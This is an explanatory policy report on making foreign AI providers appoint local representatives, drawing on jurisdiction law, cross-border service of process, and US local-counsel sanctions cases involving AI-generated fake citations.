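# Requiring foreign AI providers to name a local representative: lessons from US local counsel

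## Why regulators struggle to reach AI providers abroad

A domestic representative is a person or firm inside a country that a foreign company must name to deal with that country's authorities. In July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's newswire report *AI*, Italy's data-protection authority fined Character Technologies, the US company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for several breaches of privacy law. One breach was the company's delay in naming its representative in the European Union. Until it did, the authority had no representative in the Union to contact, even though the law covered the chatbot.

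Before lawmakers turned to AI, they required makers of medical devices, online platforms and companies that handle personal data to name local representatives. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, now extends this duty to many foreign "providers", meaning companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on a market under their own name. South Korea has its own version. The matter became more pressing in August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks) took effect (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises providers of these models. Most of the leading developers of such models are American or Chinese, and a company can sell access to a model across the EU without opening an office there.

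### Applying a law abroad and enforcing it there

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to apply its rules to people and conduct (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to make people comply (enforcement jurisdiction). The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice upheld Turkey's right to prosecute a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas. The court allowed states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to conduct beyond their borders, but said that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it.

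Lawmakers can therefore write rules that apply well beyond where their officers can enforce them. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024) examines this problem under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also covers companies with no presence in the Union. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators coordinate, commissioned the study. The Dutch regulator wanted to know how to collect a fine from a foreign company that had failed to name a representative.

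Even a state's power to make rules is limited to matters with which it has a real connection. The usual grounds are that the conduct happened on its territory, that the wrongdoer is its national, or that conduct elsewhere had a substantial effect at home. The GDPR's test is looser and covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour. Kastlová calls this reach "controversial at best" and expects foreign authorities to be more willing to refuse help with it. An AI rule that covers providers with only a handful of local users is likely to meet the same objection.

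Enforcement is the main difficulty. Regulators are organs of the state, so they cannot audit a company or enter its premises in another country unless that country consents, even if the company agrees. On this view, a European inspector invited to examine a developer's records in San Francisco would still need the agreement of the US authorities.

Foreign authorities sometimes help. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, has signed memoranda on privacy enforcement with the Dutch and Irish regulators. These are voluntary, and the Dutch one covers only conduct that would be unlawful, or close to it, in both countries. Mutual legal assistance treaties between the United States and EU members are binding, but they serve criminal cases. Either arrangement would help little in enforcing an AI duty with no American counterpart, such as keeping technical documentation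 ready for a regulator.

Regulators also struggle to collect fines abroad, because courts generally do not enforce another state's penalties. *Dicey, Morris & Collins*, the leading English textbook on the subject, states that English courts will not enforce the penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign state. American courts decline to enforce foreign judgments that punish rather than compensate. Kastlová concludes that a European privacy fine would almost certainly be uncollectable in the United States. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments does not help, because it excludes administrative matters and privacy, and the United States had signed but not ratified it when Kastlová wrote.

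An Arizona court once recognised a Canadian securities regulator's claim for its investigation costs because the sum was compensation. An order for costs may therefore be easier to enforce abroad than a fine, though Kastlová considers the prospects uncertain. Her pessimism about enforcement applies only to companies with no establishment, representative or assets in the Union. If a company has property there, the regulator can go after that property under local law.

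### Serving papers across a border

Before taking a company to court, an authority or a claimant normally has to serve it, which means delivering the legal papers in a way the law accepts as notice. Service matters because a foreign court deciding whether to recognise a judgment will check that the defendant had proper notice.

For court papers that cross a border, the main instrument is the Hague Service Convention of 1965, which had 84 member states by mid-2024. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, or HCCH, which looks after the treaty, outlines a procedure with few steps:

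1. A court or judicial officer in the sending state fills in a model form and sends it, with the papers, to the Central Authority of the receiving state.
2. The Central Authority serves the papers under its own law, or arranges for another body to do so.
3. The receiving state returns a certificate that confirms service or gives the reason it failed.

Where the Hague Service Convention applies, its channels are the only lawful ones for serving documents. Besides service through a Central Authority, it allows consular delivery, post and direct contact between judicial officers, but a member state may object to these. A court may not give judgment against an absent defendant until it has proof of effective service, so a delay at the Central Authority holds up the whole case.

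Serving legal documents abroad often takes months. HCCH's *Summary of Responses to the 2022 Service Questionnaire* (2024) reports how long respondents took to carry out incoming requests for service in 2022. Only 7% took less than a month, while 37% took one to three months, 45% three to six months, 7% six to twelve months, and 4% more than a year.

China, home to many of the strongest open-weight AI models (models whose parameters anyone can download), is among the slower countries in which to serve legal papers. HCCH's *China*, the country's entry in the Convention's directory, gives a time of around six months, up from three to four months in March 2021. It also requires a Chinese translation and records objections to service by post and to direct contact between officials. The Chinese Ministry of Justice's *The Most Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* shows why service takes so long.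 A request goes from the ministry to the Supreme People's Court, then to a provincial high court, an intermediate court and finally a local court, and the proof of service returns by the same route. The ministry offers no way to speed this up and treats papers that arrive by post from abroad as invalidly served.

A regulator may be worse off than a private litigant because the Convention covers only "civil or commercial" matters. In the HCCH survey, 26% of respondents had run into problems interpreting that phrase, and most of those doubted whether it covered administrative matters at all. A notice from an AI regulator that demands documents or announces a fine is an administrative act in most legal systems, so the regulator may be unable to use even the Convention's slow process.

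As HCCH notes, each country's own law decides whether legal papers must be sent abroad. If that law treats delivery to a named person inside the country as delivery to the company, the papers don't have to cross a border and the Hague Service Convention does not apply. This is the main legal reason for requiring a foreign company to name a local representative.

A litigation paper from the American Bar Association (2025) describes how claimants can avoid the Central Authority by serving some Chinese companies through a US affiliate or the companies' US lawyers. According to the paper, a judgment won this way may be unenforceable in China. The method therefore suits cases where the defendant has money in the United States.

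### Four tests for a rule

Quick service can thus leave an authority with a judgment it cannot collect, and it is worth asking separately what a rule achieves at each stage. Four tests cover the ground:

- Serve: can the authority deliver a notice inside the country that counts in law as notice to the provider?
- Get information: can it obtain complete and accurate answers from someone with access to the provider's records and engineers?
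- Change conduct: can it get the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw the model or service?
- Collect money: can it turn a fine into a payment?

A regulator can impose fines and still fail to collect most of the money. The clearest figures come from outside AI. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against many kinds of websites and apps. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, reports that by October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount.

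But once a service complies, Ofcom has no power to ask a court to restrict it over an unpaid fine alone. Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online safety work, gives the example of a service that blocks British visitors or introduces proper age checks but doesn't pay its fine.

The 2% figure can't be applied directly to large AI developers, because Ofcom's early cases concentrated on small, risky services, nearly all based overseas. Griffiths expects bigger companies to pay more readily. They also usually have assets in Britain, where the procedure is ordinary debt collection, with a court judgment followed by bailiffs.

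### Whom a law can require

Laws differ a good deal in the kind of person they make a foreign company name. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

1. An agent for service receives legal papers for the company and has no further duties.
2. A representative with tasks also answers the authorities and holds documents, under a written mandate that sets out its duties and powers.
3. A licensed professional, typically a lawyer, risks personal discipline or the loss of a licence for neglecting the role.
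4. A representative who is liable can have to pay for the company's breaches as well as its own.
5. A subsidiary with staff and assets gives the authority people to question and property to seize.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) has surveyed several kinds of local representative in European law. The German Banking Act requires a bank that outsources work to a company outside the EU to have that company appoint a domestic agent, who only receives official documents. The GDPR's representative is a contact point for regulators and the public. Regulators may fine it for failing in its own duties but not for violations by the company it represents.

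The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets authorities hold a platform's legal representative liable for the platform's breaches. The regulation on electronic health records goes further by imposing joint and several liability, meaning that an authority can demand the whole sum from either the manufacturer or its representative. According to Taylor Wessing, early laws said little about a representative's own liability, but recent ones increasingly provide for it. The AI Act's "authorised representative" works under a written mandate and has some legal exposure of its own. In American courts, a lawyer from outside the jurisdiction who appears in a single case (*pro hac vice*) usually has to work alongside a locally licensed one.

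The order is only a rough guide to strength. A representative who is legally liable but has no money is no better for collecting a fine than an agent who only receives mail. A well-funded subsidiary may be a separate company in law, so a fine on the parent does not automatically reach the subsidiary's assets. In practice, strength depends on whether the named person has the information, the authority within the company, and the money that a given test requires.

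Without those, the result is paper compliance, where a company meets the wording of a rule, for instance by naming a representative, but doesn't achieve the rule's purpose. Suppose a provider names a firm that rents out office addresses. The form is complete and the regulator's letters arrive, but the person who opens them has never spoken to an engineer and can only forward them abroad. That provider passes the first test and may well fail the other three.

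### The case for a mandate and the main doubt

In *GDPR EU representative enforcement continues*, Tim Bell argues for mandates on enforcement grounds, calling a law that nobody can enforce "more of a request than a rule". Bell runs DataRep, which sells representative services, so he has a stake in the answer, but the argument is sound regardless. A regulator will find it hard to establish from another continent whether a chatbot mishandles children's data, but it can check in a few minutes whether the provider has named a representative. If the provider hasn't, the authority can prove that breach at once and use it to press the company to negotiate. Once the provider appoints a representative, the authority has a domestic contact. Some EU laws also give companies an incentive to appoint one. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, for example, a company with a representative answers mainly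 to the country where that representative sits, while a company without one may face the authorities of every member state. For a provider that intends to stay in the market, naming a representative costs less than ignoring the duty.

A duty to appoint a local representative is itself a law applied abroad, so a company that ignores a regulator's other demands can ignore this one too. When Italy's regulator questioned DeepSeek's companies in January 2025, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The duty may therefore mostly bind companies that would have answered the regulator anyway. Kastlová worries that unenforceable provisions discredit the law around them, and she objects that legislators have left regulators to work out which ones are enforceable. The legal scholar Dan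 Svantesson calls such claims "bark jurisdiction", though he accepts that an unenforceable rule can still work through a company's concern for its reputation. Much depends on what the provider stands to lose in the country, such as paying customers, staff, property or its good name. A provider that offers its model as a free download and employs nobody there has very little at risk, and a duty to name a representative does not by itself change that.

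## How US courts hold local counsel responsible for outside lawyers

American courts have long dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Each state licenses its own lawyers, so a lawyer from California normally has no right to argue a case in Oregon. A court can admit an outside lawyer *pro hac vice* ("for this occasion"), but a locally licensed lawyer, known as local counsel, must usually join the case. Local counsel is within the judge's reach and could lose their licence. The outside lawyer also wants permission that only the court can give, unlike a provider that offers its model as a free download.

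### Getting into a case, and out of it

Procedures differ in detail, but the rules of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon are fairly typical:

1. The outside lawyer, who must be in good standing with another American bar, finds a local lawyer who already practises before the court.
2. The outside lawyer files a motion (a formal request to the judge), pays a fee, and certifies having professional liability insurance that will last through any appeal. Local counsel often certifies in the same motion that they have read the rule and will serve.
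3. The judge in charge of the case grants or refuses the motion.
4. From then on, the clerk arranges hearings and calls through local counsel unless the judge directs otherwise.
5. A lawyer who wants to leave generally needs the judge's permission, unless a colleague from the same firm stays on or a replacement steps in at the same moment. An outside lawyer who asks to leave must also tell the judge whether local counsel objects.

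Utah's state courts give local counsel more of this responsibility. According to the Utah State Bar's *Ethics Opinion 17-09* (2017), local counsel must live in the state, make the motion to admit the outside lawyer, and file a written consent to appear. They stay on the case until another Utah lawyer replaces them.

A judge who allows an outside lawyer to appear in a case can also revoke that permission. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), Judge Kelly Rankin weighed society's interest in ethical conduct, the client's right to choose a lawyer, and the hardship that removing the lawyer would cause.

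Outside lawyers cannot easily avoid the admission process, though some try. The Oregon court does not let a lawyer without admission appear, file or sign anything, even under supervision, and a company can act in court only through a lawyer. Winston & Strawn's *Collateral Damage and Personal Liability for Local Counsel* (2025) describes a Florida patent case in which the lead lawyer never applied for admission and ran the case through local counsel. The magistrate judge recommended sanctions against local counsel for allowing it.

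### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure attaches a promise to every paper that a lawyer puts before a federal court. Whoever signs, files, submits or later argues for the paper certifies, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, that:

- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law;
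- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's facts have a reasonable basis.

Judges apply an objective test, asking what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so they can sanction a lawyer who meant no harm. The sanction should be no harsher than needed to deter misconduct. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the duty is personal and that a lawyer can't delegate it.

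Jeremy Sugg, a North Carolina lawyer, points out that Rule 11 does not distinguish between lead and local counsel. In *The Myth of "Local Counsel"*, he recalls signing the first pleading in a complicated case after reading it and the supporting case law. A year later he wondered whether his out-of-state colleagues had properly investigated the facts, and whether he should have signed at all.

Local counsel need not redo all the outside lawyer's work. The official notes to the federal rule allow for how much time a signer had and whether they depended on another lawyer. Sugg quotes a 1985 article by William Schwarzer, who argued that a signer can satisfy the duty by obtaining the results of someone else's inquiry. This standard seems workable for AI representatives too. A representative in Dublin could not rerun a developer's safety tests before signing its technical documentation, but could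 insist on seeing the test reports and speaking to the people who wrote them.

### How much local counsel must do

Courts disagree about how much responsibility local counsel should bear for outside lawyers. Sugg found a different rule in each of North Carolina's three federal districts. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 387* describes how courts in Washington, D.C., changed their rule in 2022. A Delaware lawyer writing for the American Bankruptcy Institute in about 2011 found courts at both extremes.

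| Court | Filings | Hearings and other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, federal | No signing duty in the admission rule | Must "meaningfully participate" in preparation and trial |
| North Carolina, Middle District | Review and sign everything | Attend pretrial conferences, trial, and any hearing that could decide the case |
| North Carolina, Eastern District | Can sign without making the Rule 11 certification | Act as the court's contact and check that papers follow its procedures |
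| North Carolina, Western District | Depends on the judge | Accompany the outside lawyer to all hearings unless excused |
| Utah, state | Sign the first pleading and file all papers under their own electronic signature | Be reachable by the court and opponents; take over if the outside lawyer fails to appear |
| Washington DC, local | No fixed duty | Make "reasonable efforts" to keep the outside lawyer within the professional rules |
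| Delaware, federal | File all papers | Attend all proceedings unless excused |
| Northern Ohio, bankruptcy (about 2011) | No local counsel needed | None |

Courts can easily check whether local counsel signed every filing, but a signature is little evidence that anyone read the document. In 2017, one side in a patent dispute asked a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina to throw out a motion because the other side's local counsel had not signed it as the judge's standing order required (*Composite Resources, Inc. vs. Combat Medical Systems, LLC*). The judge refused because local counsel's typed name on the motion was enough to show that he had authorised it and to make him answerable under Rule 11, though it did not show whether he had done any work on it.

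Washington, D.C., moved the other way and loosened its rule. The old rule required local counsel to sign every later filing, attend every later hearing and be ready to take over the case. The committee that advises the D.C. Court of Appeals first proposed to keep those duties, then recommended a general duty to supervise, which the court adopted. The new rule spares clients the cost of a second lawyer at every hearing. It also makes a breach harder to prove, because a judge has to decide what efforts were reasonable, whereas missing a hearing was enough to breach the old rule.

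Utah's approach falls somewhere between these. The Utah State Bar considered what local counsel must do when the client wants them to do as little as possible. It concluded that a lawyer who acts only as a "mail drop" breaks the professional rules, but that supervision need not be expensive. The outside lawyer can copy local counsel into important correspondence, include them in client meetings by phone, and send them drafts well before the deadline. The client can agree to a limited role for local counsel, but if the outside lawyer is doing serious damage, local counsel must tell the client and, where necessary, the court, regardless of that agreement.

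### An early case of paper compliance

Hurst's April 2007 Superior Court decision in *Terrence M. Goodwin vs. Fuji Electric Co., Ltd* describes an older practice in Rhode Island in which a local lawyer joined a case, asked the court to admit an outside lawyer, and then withdrew. This left the outside lawyer alone in a court whose rules they might not know. Partly in response, the state's Supreme Court amended its admission rule to require the sponsoring lawyer to certify that they were actively practising "out of an office located in this state".

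Out-of-state firms responded by acquiring nominal offices. The Boston firm in Goodwin's case had a lawyer with a Rhode Island licence, Adam Larson, who gave a Providence address and a Rhode Island phone number when he first appeared for the defendants in 2005. In January 2007 he asked the court to admit his colleague Christopher Parkerson, and certified that he practised from an office in the state. The address belonged to another law firm that rented out its conference room, and the phone line forwarded calls to Boston. None of the Boston firm's lawyers had a desk, a filing cabinet or a computer there, and Larson conceded that he had not been in Rhode Island for a year. He had also told the court that Parkerson had represented the client for a long time, but Parkerson had done so for 38 days at most.

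Judge Hurst refused the admission. She found it appropriate for the two lawyers to pay their opponent's legal fees and $1,200 towards the court's costs, subject to a further hearing at which they could object. She noted that other firms had deleted the words about an office from the court's standard form and then blamed clerical error. The Boston firm was exposed because its opponent objected and the judge asked a young associate where Larson's office was.

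### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

The clearest recent ruling on local counsel who lend only their name comes from the federal court in Oregon. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in 2021 over control of the family's winery, seeking $12 million according to the ABA Journal. Her lawyer was Stephen Brigandi of San Diego, and she asked Timothy Murphy, a Portland lawyer, to serve as local counsel. Murphy signed Brigandi's application to appear in the case and attested that he had read and understood the rule on local counsel.

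In December 2024, after an early mistake by Brigandi, Judge Mark Clarke warned the parties that he took breaches of the local rules seriously, and advised that Murphy should "help ensure compliance". A month later, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), Murphy emailed that Brigandi would handle all aspects of the motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial). Between January and May 2025, Brigandi filed three briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The defendants pointed out the first fakes in April. Brigandi eventually filed amended briefs that removed the false sources but kept the legal claims they had supported. Clarke called this an attempted coverup.

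In his first sanctions order, in December 2025, Clarke struck out the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because the evidence suggested that a client had helped produce the false citations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). He fined Brigandi $15,500, at $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each false quotation. He also cancelled an earlier order letting Murphy withdraw, and told Murphy to explain why he should not be sanctioned too.

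Murphy had not written or signed the briefs. He said his role was mostly to help with settlement strategy, because he knew landlord and tenant law. He glanced at the first motion three days after Brigandi filed it and did not look at the later ones. His main defence was that "meaningfully participate" is vague. He argued that neither the rule nor the December warning told him to "serve as a check on, or guarantor of, Mr. Brigandi's legal work". He also argued that any failure was an error of judgment, not a wilful breach.

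Clarke rejected this on 23 March 2026, in an opinion from which The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* reprints long passages. His reasoning has several strands:

- Murphy had notice. The December warning named local counsel's role, and Brigandi went on breaking the rules in ways that were easy to spot. One motion falsely certified that it was under the word limit.
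- Murphy had grounds for suspicion. He had discovered that Couvrette and Brigandi were pursuing duplicate litigation without telling him, and by his own account had "serious concerns" about working with them. He consulted the state bar and decided to withdraw once the briefing was over. Clarke doubted that the bar had advised him to "hold his breath and cover his eyes" in the meantime.
- Murphy had vouched for Brigandi, who could not have entered the case without a local sponsor.

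From these facts Clarke concluded that Murphy's decision to exercise no oversight was wilful. He added that meaningful participation does not ordinarily require local counsel to check an outside lawyer's citations, but does require them to do more than supply a bar number and sign the application.

The briefs caused the defendants $94,704.38 in reasonable fees and costs. Clarke ordered Murphy to pay 15% of that ($14,205.66) and Brigandi to pay the other 85% ($80,498.72). With his fine, Brigandi owed $95,998.72. Murphy offered never to serve as local counsel in the district again, but Clarke instead ordered him to attach the opinion to any future application he sponsors there. This uses no court resources, and an AI regulator could easily do the same by making a representative disclose past failures whenever it takes on a new provider.

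The ruling gives less guidance on the vague wording than its tone suggests. Clarke could call the breach wilful because Murphy had been warned and had suspicions of his own. A local lawyer with no warning or suspicions who read the briefs quickly and missed the fakes might well avoid that finding. Simple Justice's *The Perils Of Pro Hac*, a post by a lawyer with more than 40 years in practice, goes further than Clarke did and argues that local counsel must make certain no phony citation gets through. Anyone drafting a similar duty for AI representatives would do better to list the tasks. "Read each response before it goes to the regulator, and keep a record of what you asked" leaves much less room for Murphy's defence than "participate meaningfully in the provider's compliance".

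### Signing without reading

Murphy breached a duty to take part in the case. When local counsel has signed a filing, Rule 11 gives the court a simpler way to hold them responsible. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, February 2025), three lawyers for the plaintiffs signed motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist.

Rudwin Ayala wrote the motions and used his firm's in-house AI tool to add case law without checking it. Rankin revoked his admission and fined him $3,000. The only contribution from his supervisor, Michael Morgan, was to suggest excluding one term. Taly Goody was local counsel. In a statement reproduced by the University at Buffalo School of Law (2025), Morgan described that role as sponsoring admissions and advising on local rules. Neither Morgan nor Goody appears to have received the motions before filing, yet their electronic signatures were on them. Rankin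 fined each $1,000. He reasoned that it didn't matter whether they had approved these particular signatures, because they at least knew of Ayala's practice of adding their names.

Rankin thought that if either lawyer had looked, they might have noticed something odd, because the fake citations lacked page references and full dates. He also observed that Goody was only "technically local counsel". She held a Wyoming licence, but her firm was in California and this was her only case in the district.

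The most sweeping order so far concerns both sides of one case. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees, and each side had an outside lawyer and a local one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of 8 June 2026, both outside lawyers filed briefs with AI-generated citations they had not verified. Judge Sharion Aycock revoked their admissions, barred them from the court for two years, and fined Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, $2,500 and Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, $3,500.

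The two local lawyers had been careless to different degrees. Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway discussed Wilson's drafts with her but did not check the citations. Mark McClinton did not know that Williams was filing the motions, and had let her add his signature to earlier papers without reading them. Aycock found that both were negligent but that neither had acted in bad faith. She fined each of them $1,000, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar, although Ridgeway had since audited all of her side's filings and both lawyers had already reported themselves to the bar.

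Losing all four lawyers also hurt the clients. Aycock had already cancelled the trial, and she now gave each side 60 days to find new counsel. If Withers neither found a new lawyer nor chose to represent himself, she would dismiss his case. A regulator that disqualifies a provider's representative faces the same problem, so the rule should say in advance whether the provider can keep doing business while it looks for another.

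Other judges have been more lenient. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach over AI-generated citations but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge did not sanction local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it.

### What gives the duty force

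These sums are small beside the revenue of a law firm, let alone an AI company. Most of the force comes from the setting.

Courts control which outside lawyers can appear before them, and an outside lawyer must name local counsel before doing anything else. Judges therefore don't have to track down lawyers who failed to appoint one. The US trademark office has similar control over foreign applicants because it requires them to use a US-licensed lawyer. By contrast, a chatbot usually reaches users in a country without anyone there approving it, so the regulator finds out later, if at all, that the provider has no representative.

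Clients also risk a default judgment if they don't appear. In a case described by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the clerk entered a default judgment against IBSpot.com on 8 October 2025. The company then found a lawyer, and by 24 October a local lawyer had appeared for it. Three days later, he asked the court to admit a New York colleague and swore to remain responsible for the colleague's conduct and filings.

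The local lawyer's licence is also at risk. Judges in Oregon and Mississippi sent their orders to the state bar, which can suspend or disbar a lawyer whatever the size of the fine. A company that sells representation to hundreds of AI providers has no comparable licence to lose unless the law creates one, for example by registering representatives and striking off the negligent ones.

Rule 11 also applies this duty to each filing, and local counsel in the Middle District of North Carolina has to read and sign every paper. A representative who certifies an AI provider's compliance only once, on appointment, has little reason to check it again.

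One judge sees the whole case. Clarke had written the December warning and seen the later breaches, so he could consider Murphy's email in light of both. If a provider's representative answers to a privacy regulator one month and an AI regulator the next, neither may notice a pattern of breaches.

Opponents also help expose problems. The defendants spotted the fake cases in Oregon and raised the suspicion in Wyoming, and Goodwin challenged the Providence office. They had a strong incentive to read closely, and fake citations are among the easiest falsehoods to check. Opponents don't normally read an AI provider's safety documentation, and its claims about how a model behaves are much harder to test.

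It is uncertain how well these rules prevent misconduct. Sanctions orders record only the failures, and there is no count of the bad filings that local counsel stopped. The blogger at Simple Justice has refused to sponsor lawyers he didn't know, which is what the rule should encourage. But he also describes the ordinary role as thin and poorly paid: submitting the motion, answering the odd question about local practice, and forwarding stray papers. A client who commented on his post did not want to pay twice or expect local counsel to check a specialist's work. Providers will make the same complaint about representatives, and it will be partly fair if the representatives lack the expertise to review what they sign.

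### Local counsel against the four tests

Requiring local counsel works well for serving papers, but only after a party has decided to take part in a case and local counsel has appeared. Under the rules of Utah's federal court, local counsel receives the papers in the case. A claimant must still deliver the first papers to a foreign company in the ordinary way, across a border if necessary. An AI rule therefore has to require providers to appoint a representative before any dispute and give that representative power to accept the first notice.

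Judges also get information about the lawyers. All four lawyers in the Mississippi case came to a hearing and explained who had drafted what and with which tool. When Williams claimed a clash with another hearing, Aycock checked and found that the other court had already postponed it. Judges can learn less about the client's affairs, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality. The D.C. Bar advises that local counsel would generally need the client's consent even to report misconduct by lead counsel during the representation. A provider that appoints its defence lawyer as its AI representative could therefore give the regulator a contact who is bound to keep secrets from it. A rule could avoid this by requiring different people for the two jobs, or by listing documents that the representative must hand over regardless of confidentiality.

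Courts can quickly change conduct within a case by striking a brief, removing a lawyer or dismissing a claim. Local counsel can also refuse to sign filings, warn the client, or ask the judge to revoke the outside lawyer's admission. None of these powers extends to how the client runs its business. A local lawyer defending a manufacturer cannot order a recall, and an AI representative with the same powers could refuse to submit a misleading report but could not withdraw the model.

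Local counsel answers for conduct in the case but does not pay the client's judgment. Murphy's $14,205.66 was a share of the costs that the bad briefs had caused. A week after that order, the court granted the defendants summary judgment on a counterclaim for breach of contract, and the plaintiffs must pay whatever they owe on it. Lawyers can also be slow to pay their own sanctions. Vaquill reports that Brigandi had not paid his $15,500 fine by 12 June 2026, and that the court ordered him to show why it should not hold him in contempt. Some EU laws do make a representative liable for the company's breaches, but under a rule that copied only the American practice, a provider could leave its fine unpaid even if its representative were licensed, diligent and honest.

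## US rules that make foreign firms name an agent or a licensed lawyer

Local counsel help only once a case is under way, so a claimant must get the first papers to a foreign company some other way. Two US rules deal with this in advance. Foreign carmakers must name an agent to receive legal papers, and since 2019 foreign trademark applicants have had to use a US-licensed lawyer. The trademark rule is the closest so far to a large trial of licensed representatives. It gave the authorities people they could punish, but lawyers began renting out their names before it took effect.

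### An agent who receives papers

Since 1966, any manufacturer that offers a motor vehicle or vehicle part for import into the United States has had to name an agent there. Under section 30164 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer files the name in writing with the Secretary of Transportation. A notice delivered to the agent's office or home then counts as delivered to the manufacturer, both in court and in a regulator's proceedings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the scheme. According to its *Designation of Agents*, manufacturers must name an agent who is a permanent US resident before they offer anything for import. NHTSA reworded its regulation because manufacturers kept making the same mistakes in their filings.

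If a manufacturer names no agent, the authorities can still serve it by posting the notice in the Secretary's office. An AI law could easily copy this by treating a notice on the regulator's website as service on any provider without a representative. But this form of service would be a weakness if a foreign court later had to decide whether to enforce the result.

The statute did little more than this for 46 years. In 2012 Congress authorised the Secretary to make imports conditional on naming an agent, handing over required records, responding to inspection requests and carrying out recalls. The Secretary must let a manufacturer put its case before restricting its imports, and must give it a way to apply for reinstatement. Congress exempted established carmakers that already certified their vehicles and had a current agent on file, so the burden falls mainly on newcomers.

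The import condition affects manufacturers' behaviour far more than the agent does, because customs officers can hold a container of tyres at the port, whereas an AI model does not pass through a comparable checkpoint.

### When a subsidiary counts as the agent

Courts can treat a foreign company's local subsidiary as its agent for service even if the company never appointed it. After his parents died in a car crash in Illinois in 1983, Herwig Schlunk sued Volkswagen's American subsidiary, which denied having designed or assembled their car. He then added the German parent company to the case and served it by delivering the papers to the subsidiary. The German company objected that he should have sent them to Germany under the Hague Service Convention. The Illinois courts disagreed, holding that the subsidiary was the German company's agent for service under state law. The German company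 owned all of the subsidiary, their boards overlapped heavily, and the subsidiary was the exclusive importer and distributor of the German company's cars.

In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld service on a German company through its US subsidiary. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Court that local law decides whether papers have to go abroad, and so whether the Hague Service Convention applies. Service on the subsidiary was complete in Illinois, even though the subsidiary would obviously pass the papers on to its parent. Three justices agreed with the result but thought the Convention itself limits how far a state can go in calling service "domestic". O'Connor added that claimants who use the Convention may find it easier to enforce their judgments abroad.

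A legislature can apply the same idea to AI by making any local company that markets a provider's AI service the provider's agent for service of process. The regulator would then not have to argue about how closely the two companies are connected. The rule would not reach a provider with no such local company.

### Consent to be sued

A US court needs both proof that the legal papers reached the defendant and power over the defendant, known as personal jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over a British manufacturer whose metal-cutting machine had injured a New Jersey worker's hand. The manufacturer sold its machines in the United States through a distributor in Ohio.

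Members of Congress have introduced the Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act several times since 2009, but it has not passed. It would make foreign manufacturers of drugs, medical devices, consumer products, chemicals and pesticides register an agent in a state with a substantial connection to their sales. Registering would count as consent to be sued there, and goods from an unregistered manufacturer could not enter the country. Opponents argued that trading partners would see the requirement as a trade barrier and retaliate against American exporters. Lawmakers who propose a similar duty for AI providers should expect the same objection.

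### The AI LEAD Act

Congress has before it a similar clause for AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would make AI developers liable for harm much as manufacturers are for defective products. Its fourth title covers foreign developers:

- Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer must name an agent for service of process. It files the agent's written acceptance with the Attorney General, along with both parties' full names and addresses.
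- The agent must be a permanent US resident.
- The developer has 15 days to report any change of agent or contact details.
- A developer that names nobody may not deploy any AI system in the country, and the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction to stop it.
- The Attorney General keeps a public register of agents.

The written acceptance is worth copying because it makes it harder to name an agent who has never heard of the company. The register would let an injured person find the agent without asking the developer.

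The bill does not define "foreign developer", so it is unclear whether a Chinese company that releases its models through a Delaware subsidiary would count. "Developer" covers anyone who codes an AI system, even for personal use, so a hobbyist abroad who posts a model online may need an American agent too. Naming an agent would not count as consent to be sued. The bill sets no fine for failing to name an agent, and private claimants could not sue over the failure. The ban on deployment therefore depends on an injunction, which a US judge would struggle to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country.

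A separate clause may do more to get victims paid. If the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise beyond reach, the court may make the "deployer" (whoever uses or operates the system) pay what the developer would have owed, and the deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer joins the case and can pay, the judge must release a deployer that has done nothing wrong. American businesses would have good reason to check whether a foreign supplier could be sued before they build its model into their products. The clause would not help someone harmed by a chatbot that a foreign company runs itself, because the deployer and the developer are the same company.

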